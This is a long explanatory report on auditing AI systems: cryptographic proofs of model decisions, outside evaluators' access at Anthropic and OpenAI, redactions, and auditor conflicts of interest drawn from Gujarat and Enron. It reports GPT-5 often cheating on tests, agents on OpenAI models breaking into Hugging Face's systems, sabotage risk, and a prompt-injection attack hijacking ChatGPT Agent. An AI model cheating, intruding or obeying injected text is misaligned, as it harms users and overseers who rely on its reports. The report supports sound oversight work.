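With real applicants, the auditor runs fewer evaluations but must still collect all 10,000 applications. With artificial applications from a public program, the auditor needs to generate only about 100, because a short random number can describe the whole set. If that number comes from a public lottery held after the lender commits to its model, the lender can do its share of the work once and any number of auditors can check it. However, results for artificial applicants may not hold for real ones, especially in small groups.

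The method also assumes that the auditor and the owner usually agree on the right answer. The tolerance must exceed twice their average disagreement, so if they judge 2 per cent of cases differently, it must be more than 4 points. A tolerance of 1 point would require them to differ on fewer than one case in 200. This is realistic for a calculation such as whether the score was above 0.60, but probably not for human judgements such as whether a welfare claim deserved investigation.

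The owner must not be able to change the model after seeing the test cases, and the auditor's own 100 evaluations must use the real model. Couteau and colleagues assume the model is fixed and suggest combining their method with cryptographic proofs. The owner could commit to the model first and then prove only the answers the auditor rechecks. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, 100 proofs would cost $6.40, compared with $640 for all 10,000.

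### What a valid proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof for the refused applicant establishes that the lender knows weights w and an opening key r for which

commitment(w, r) = the published value, and f_w(x) = 0.57

The proof shows that the committed model gives a score of 0.57 for the details x. An attestation supports much the same claim if the chip is sound. Both confirm which model was used and the result of one specified calculation.

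Neither method shows that the input x is true. The applicant can check the details she wrote, but the lender may also have used a report from a credit agency that confused her with someone else. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* warns that applicants could hide instructions to a language model in their proposals. An enclave would still correctly sign the resulting decision.

A proof about many applicants also depends on who they are. Kroll and colleagues point out that an official running the visa lottery could add invented entries and give friends any places those entries win. A lender could likewise prove a small approval gap on 10,000 applications that it had chosen or made up. To prevent this, the auditor has to select the cases or compare them with records from outside the company. Proofs of training have the same problem. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit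 does not protect against an owner who manipulates the data before committing to it.

Whoever writes the test decides what the proof means. In the first section's example, the lender could validly prove a gap of either zero or 50 percentage points, depending on the definition of the gap. A regulator therefore has to specify the measure, the groups and the acceptable limit before the lender starts computing.

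Kroll and colleagues accept that nobody writes a learned model's rule directly, so policymakers have to decide which properties the rule should have before anyone can prove that it has them. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes often lie in society and not in the code. Rotterdam could have proved that it calculated every welfare recipient's risk score correctly, but the model would still have given people higher scores for being young or speaking poor Dutch.

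## What access have outside evaluators had at leading AI companies?

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer, but not whether the model's developer has judged its dangers correctly. To check that, outsiders need the company's internal test results, its unreleased models and time with its staff. The leading AI companies have given outsiders more of this access since 2023, mostly by choice and largely on their own terms. METR, the nonprofit that criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, has done much of the published evaluation work.

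### From test queries to internal documents

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The team did not have the final version of the model and had not fine-tuned it, and said that reliably judging the model's dangerous abilities would require both. It took the name METR in December 2023, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its posts.

METR later described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots. It said it wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have any. It also tried to correct the belief that it officially oversaw the companies and would warn the public about anything alarming. These early tests were therefore not audits, and METR's silence about a model was not evidence that the model was safe.

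An evaluator who only sends queries can't tell whether something about the model's training has made the results misleading. For its test of GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions to answer. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident in its measurements. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning, and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although it often cheated. Sato, a METR staff member, listed METR's redactions from the published report: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

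Later that year, Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage the company's work. METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. For the next sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text so that METR could describe what the public version left out. METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear but disagreed with the reasoning in several places. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's employee survey used similar access.

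By then, METR had begun to move away from evaluating one model at a time. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent any harm the model does in that time. METR (2025) therefore planned regular assessments of each company as a whole, which it would combine into public reports on the industry.

### Government testers

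Governments have also had early access to models under voluntary agreements. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI described itself as one of the first companies to sign agreements with both the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. By then, CAISI had spent more than a year testing OpenAI's models for abilities relevant to national security, including in hacking and chemical and biological weapons.

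In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked before they attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but then combined them with a technique that hijacks the agent through text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It let the attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

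The findings let OpenAI fix the flaws. However, the account comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell from it whether CAISI found problems that the company chose not to describe.

### A pilot with four companies

In early 2026, METR carried out its first assessment of several companies at once, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company might deliberately cause harm there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March, so its conclusions do not apply to models finished after that period.

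Each company let METR use its most capable internal model at the time and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Companies often hide this reasoning from customers. The companies also gave METR non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version.

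The public report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. A reader who trusts METR can therefore assume that the published argument is more or less the real one. Without the statement, the reader would not know whether a weak argument was due to weak evidence or to many redactions.

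### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident, along with the access they might need. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research study how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. The two nonprofits published their report on 26 August.

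The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reported that the work took six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have had to rely on incomplete records. Investigators who depend on a company's files may not notice every gap.

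OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the report and did so. METR and Redwood said they had also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

They also said they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had influenced their drafting, editing and redacting. This disclosure is useful because readers can learn from a redaction statement that evidence is missing, but have no other way to tell that the writers softened a sentence.

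The investigation also covered only the incident that OpenAI had opened to outsiders. In November, California sued the company. ITPro, in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, reported that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may contest the lawsuit's allegation, but if it is even partly right, outsiders could learn little from a thorough report on one incident about how often such incidents happened.

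### Who may publish what

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations over terms told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

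Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it kept a right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted only its usual right to redact confidential information, not a right to approve the full text of a report, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract with language that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Some agreements already use that language.

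A company's right to redact an evaluator's report can have much the same effect as a right to approve it. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a safeguard is weak because it failed 40 of 100 internal tests. A company with a right of approval could block that conclusion, while one that can redact any non-public information could remove the failure count and the description of the tests, then dismiss what remains as unsupported opinion. The evaluator's main protection is being able to tell readers that the evidence existed.

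### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, giving them roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters, this access did not include customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow definitions, and METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. The day before, METR had published its own proposals for work of this kind, calling for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

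Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

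SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

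Companies have a reasonable case for starting new evaluators on the first tier. New evaluators may misread unfamiliar systems or reveal a secret by mistake, and both sides need to learn how to work together. But an evaluator who hopes for promotion to the next tier has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. A first-tier evaluator who has published no critical report may also still have found problems, because the company could have refused to approve one.

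Employee-like access, the third tier, also falls short of white-box access because it excludes the model's architecture. Even evaluators with this access may therefore lack information they need to study the model's activations properly.

### Eleven weeks of data on Anthropic's progress

The fullest example of deep access so far is a METR project that began before these tiers existed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If it was, new and dangerous abilities could appear faster than Anthropic or anyone else could prepare for them. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, who received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment from the company.

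METR got most of the data it asked for. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- historical data on the efficiency of training, and on how much computing power went into it
- numbers of staff, and which of them had contributed to which advances
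- the amount of code written across the company and in some research teams, and spending over time on running AI agents
- internal surveys and analyses of how far AI was helping.

METR also held about 15 interviews, and their agreed scope excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. Two Anthropic researchers often met with METR's staff to collect data and discuss the analysis. METR believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. Their help presumably saved METR from many mistakes, but METR also learned to interpret the data partly from the people it was assessing.

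The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic had made nearly two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year.

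The interval allows for chance variation in the scores, but not for doubts about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That figure may be lower because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals do. METR also accepts, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's early progress, the denominator in the speed-up, may have been unusually slow. In the example above, an early rate of 13.6 points a year instead of 10 would cut the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4 with no change in recent progress.

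METR allowed for such doubts in its overall conclusion. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement by METR's staff, who did not all agree, and not a confidence interval. They thought AI accounted for most of the current speed-up but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

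Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave much higher figures for their own work, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR took this figure from interviews and informal polls, and considered such reports hard to interpret. Even if they were accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. Suppose staff work takes up 55 per cent of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the rest. If AI makes the staff's work 12 times faster, the project takes about half its original time (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50).

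Access to internal models clearly affected the result. Anyone can score the models Anthropic has released, but METR could also include three that the company had finished between July and October and not released. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. That explanation doesn't fit the data once the internal models are included.

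### The private version of a risk report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

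Nothing in the public version was plainly false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But "roughly 2" would have given readers a better idea of what the company believed, and a twofold speed-up mattered under Anthropic's safety policy. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Testing Anthropic's models would not have exposed the difference between the two versions.

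METR, which had this access, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with the company's overall judgement that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low. METR added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic let METR freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

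METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is more useful than a general warning because readers can see which conclusions still have published support. For example, METR could publish the growth in the benchmark index, along with its own confidence that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. Readers can examine and dispute the method used to measure the index's growth.

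Readers now have to take METR's word for other conclusions. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. This was also one of METR's least certain conclusions, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data, so outside experts can't easily judge whether METR asked for the right things. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

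METR acknowledged that the public could not weigh this evidence and had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the withheld evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second team with the same data might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and only readers of the full report could tell how different.

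### Trade secrets and a roadmap for rivals

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Faster progress elsewhere would increase the risks that worried METR.

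The second reason is serious, because a paper explaining how a company doubled its pace of research could help every competitor do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. But both reasons apply to the same information, and an outsider can't tell which one led to a given redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had more reason than usual to protect its methods.

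Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information that the company regards as crucial intellectual property. A better contract can't remove that overlap. If a new training method makes a model both more capable and harder to control, an evaluator can't fully explain the danger without describing the method.

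Evaluators have mostly responded by asking for control over their findings and openness about what is missing, rather than an end to redaction. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

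Another option would be to show the unredacted report only to legislators or a regulator. thezvi accepts heavy redaction if METR could not have published otherwise, but suggests that Congress should demand the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then check whether METR's conclusions followed from its evidence without making the redacted details public. Each new reader would add some risk of a leak, but the commercial case against disclosure is much weaker for a reader who has a duty of confidentiality and doesn't build models.

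### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed with its own version of embedded evaluation on 16 November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked them to the voluntary accord it had signed at the White House in September. Depending on the task, according to ITPro, the evaluators can get access to model versions saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

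METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and one of monitoring. They will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

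Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It has a team of six for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for working against OpenAI's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

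These claims are precise enough for an outsider to find one of them false, which makes the exercise closer to an audit than METR's early pilots were. An outsider could not check the third claim through a test interface, because it concerns what models have already done inside the company. Apollo will also report any questions it could not assess.

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff say in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

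If an engineer told Apollo that her team had run a safety test five times and kept only the passing result, Apollo could look for the other four runs in the logs. If someone had deleted them, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, but it is weakest when no document records what happened, which is when testimony matters most.

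Critics also object to the limits on whom assessors may talk to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

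OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. These provisions help an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but do much less for an employee who wants to report a problem without the company's knowledge.

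The four agreements clearly improve on testing through an interface, but they give evaluators less access than employees have. An ordinary researcher at OpenAI can read colleagues' messages and ask questions of people sitting nearby, and often learns about problems that way before anyone writes a report.

### Protecting what evaluators see

Companies can reduce the risk of leaks without refusing access. The simplest way is to keep the material on their own premises and machines, as Anthropic does by giving METR's embedded staff company hardware and office space. During METR's study of Anthropic's research, the company also protected some details by calling unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which METR understood were not the names used internally. An evaluator can still analyse the scores under substitute names, but it is harder to match a model with a remark in an internal document.

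Reuters described two stricter measures that the companies were discussing in October. One was to have employees watch embedded evaluators as they worked. This might deter theft, but an employee would be less likely to admit a mistake to an outsider with a colleague in the room. The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups have comparable experience. A rule that applied only to individuals would be less restrictive, but METR would need separate teams that could not freely compare what they had seen.

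An evaluator's computers are another weak point, especially if they hold secrets from several competing companies. METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026. In August, it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, described briefly in *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

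## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditor?

An organisation that needs an audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. The strongest evidence that this affects what auditors report comes from a field experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which changed how a group of factories got their auditors and measured the effect on both the reports and the pollution.

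### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a false report could cost an auditor its licence.

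Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues divided 473 factories at random into two groups. They left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

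- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

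Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the limit for dust in chimney gas, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass was less likely to attract attention than an excellent result.

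| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance, though some auditors still misreported some readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement was therefore not simply a result of more honest firms moving into the reformed group.

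About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

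The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the reformed group became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and re-checks alone would be a weak deterrent.

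Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a favourable report brings the lender's auditor 20,000 in future business, and an independent body re-checks one report in five. If a re-check always exposes a false report, lying is unprofitable only if getting caught costs the auditor more than

20,000 / 0.2 = 100,000

If someone else assigns the auditors, a favourable report brings in no extra business, and even a small penalty may be enough.

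### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other industries. Many of Gujarat's auditors invented numbers, and nothing comparable has come to light among the evaluators of leading AI models. More generally, an auditor's honesty depends partly on the terms of the job, so a good reputation is not a sufficient safeguard.

A second team could easily re-check the audit of the lender by rerunning the test applications and comparing the approval gaps. It would be harder to re-check METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, because that estimate required judgement about confidential evidence, and METR's own staff did not all agree on it. If a second team reached a different figure, that would not show that either team was dishonest.

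Random assignment needs a large enough pool of auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI are turning to as a handful of small groups. If only three of them can do a particular job and two are busy, the third will get it and the assignment won't be random.

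AI companies can also influence evaluators by controlling their access, which Gujarat's factories could not do. An evaluator paid by a central fund would still need the company's models, documents and staff, and a company that volunteers for one evaluation can decline the next. Central funding would therefore leave evaluators dependent on the company unless someone else could guarantee their access.

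### Enron and the rules that followed

Financial auditors have worked under the same conflict of interest for much longer. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its audit business.

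Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to supervise the auditors of public companies. The board decides who may carry out these audits, investigates failures and imposes fines. The Act also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator had told Congress that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but the Act did not require it. Gujarat's experience suggests such a rule would have done little by itself. The state already had a three-year limit, but an auditor who had to leave one factory could still use a reputation for leniency to win work at another.

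American companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

It is hard to tell whether audits improved, because the law changed for all US public companies at once and left no obvious comparison group. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, made a partial comparison using foreign companies listed in the United States, since some countries did not let the board's inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than auditors who were not. This suggests that supervision improves audits even when the client pays the auditor.

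But it has not solved the problem. The board's inspectors concluded that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in about 46 per cent of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Credit ratings give more direct evidence of what happens when the client pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

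### METR's donors and Accenture's contracts

METR avoids the client-pays problem by relying on donations. In August, METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR accepts no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, but the companies do give it free access to their models for testing.

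Some critics still doubt METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties with Anthropic's staff and investors. METR employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its main donors have links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

These ties could bias METR in either direction. Former colleagues might give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, while donors who fear AI might prefer alarming results. METR's published work doesn't fit either pattern neatly. METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's research had sped up, but agreed that the overall risk from its models was low.

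Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead a team of evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In an earlier announcement, Anthropic described a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. Accenture also planned to train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, the firm's consultants might have more trouble selling it.

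On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists its minimum conditions for evaluators:

- AI companies should not own or govern them.
- They should have no other significant commercial business with the companies.
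- They should not accept payments or rewards that depend on their findings.

Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, although it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, because it has a similar partnership with OpenAI. It also has a reason to find faults before its own clients do, and Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. But an evaluator with no sales to protect would have the same advantages if Accenture advised it.

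A conflict of interest can affect honest people too. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who spends months in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions without noticing. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since better incentives made a large difference there.

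Strict conflict-of-interest rules would reduce an already small supply of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. This would limit favours to former and future employers, but it would also delay the hiring of people who have trained large models, who are among those best able to spot problems in them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest subcontracting and consortia, so that an organisation with expertise in one area could join others instead of covering everything itself.

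Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, set up a non-profit institute, AVERI, to promote audits and develop standards for them. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he said that accounting and testing firms or start-ups could carry out the audits, but AVERI would not. A body that writes the standards without competing for audit work has less reason to make them easy to meet. Large accounting firms have experience with confidential records, but many also sell advice on AI and would need the same scrutiny as Accenture.

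### Paying from a common fund

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that when Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better. The company justified paying its evaluator directly by the urgency of the work.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company could then not reward a favourable assessor with another contract or drop a critical one. Charities could also donate to the fund.

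The difficulty is getting companies to pay into the fund. If contributions are voluntary and one company provides 40 per cent of the money, it can threaten to leave after a bad report, and the fund's managers may start avoiding assessors who upset it. A compulsory fee based on revenue or computing power would prevent this, but only a government could impose one. The Gujarat experiment didn't test either approach, because the researchers raised the money for their pool themselves and the factories in the reformed group didn't have to contribute.

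Governments could also employ the evaluators directly. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared METR's access, the highest of its three tiers, to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But Anthropic designed the tiers and decided to admit METR, while a bank can't choose its inspectors or set the terms on which they work.

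Public funding has its own risks. A government that wants its national AI industry to grow quickly may pressure evaluators or cut their budget, and public salaries may not attract people whom AI companies also want to hire. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because they doubt that governments have enough technical expertise or can adapt fast enough. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US accounting board. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for the most lenient auditor.

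Evaluators currently negotiate with developers from a weak position, which NPR attributes to the lack of uniform rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), an industry report that sets out the leading developers' practices, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". This wording leaves much to the companies' discretion, and an evaluator who thinks an assessment is necessary cannot insist on one.

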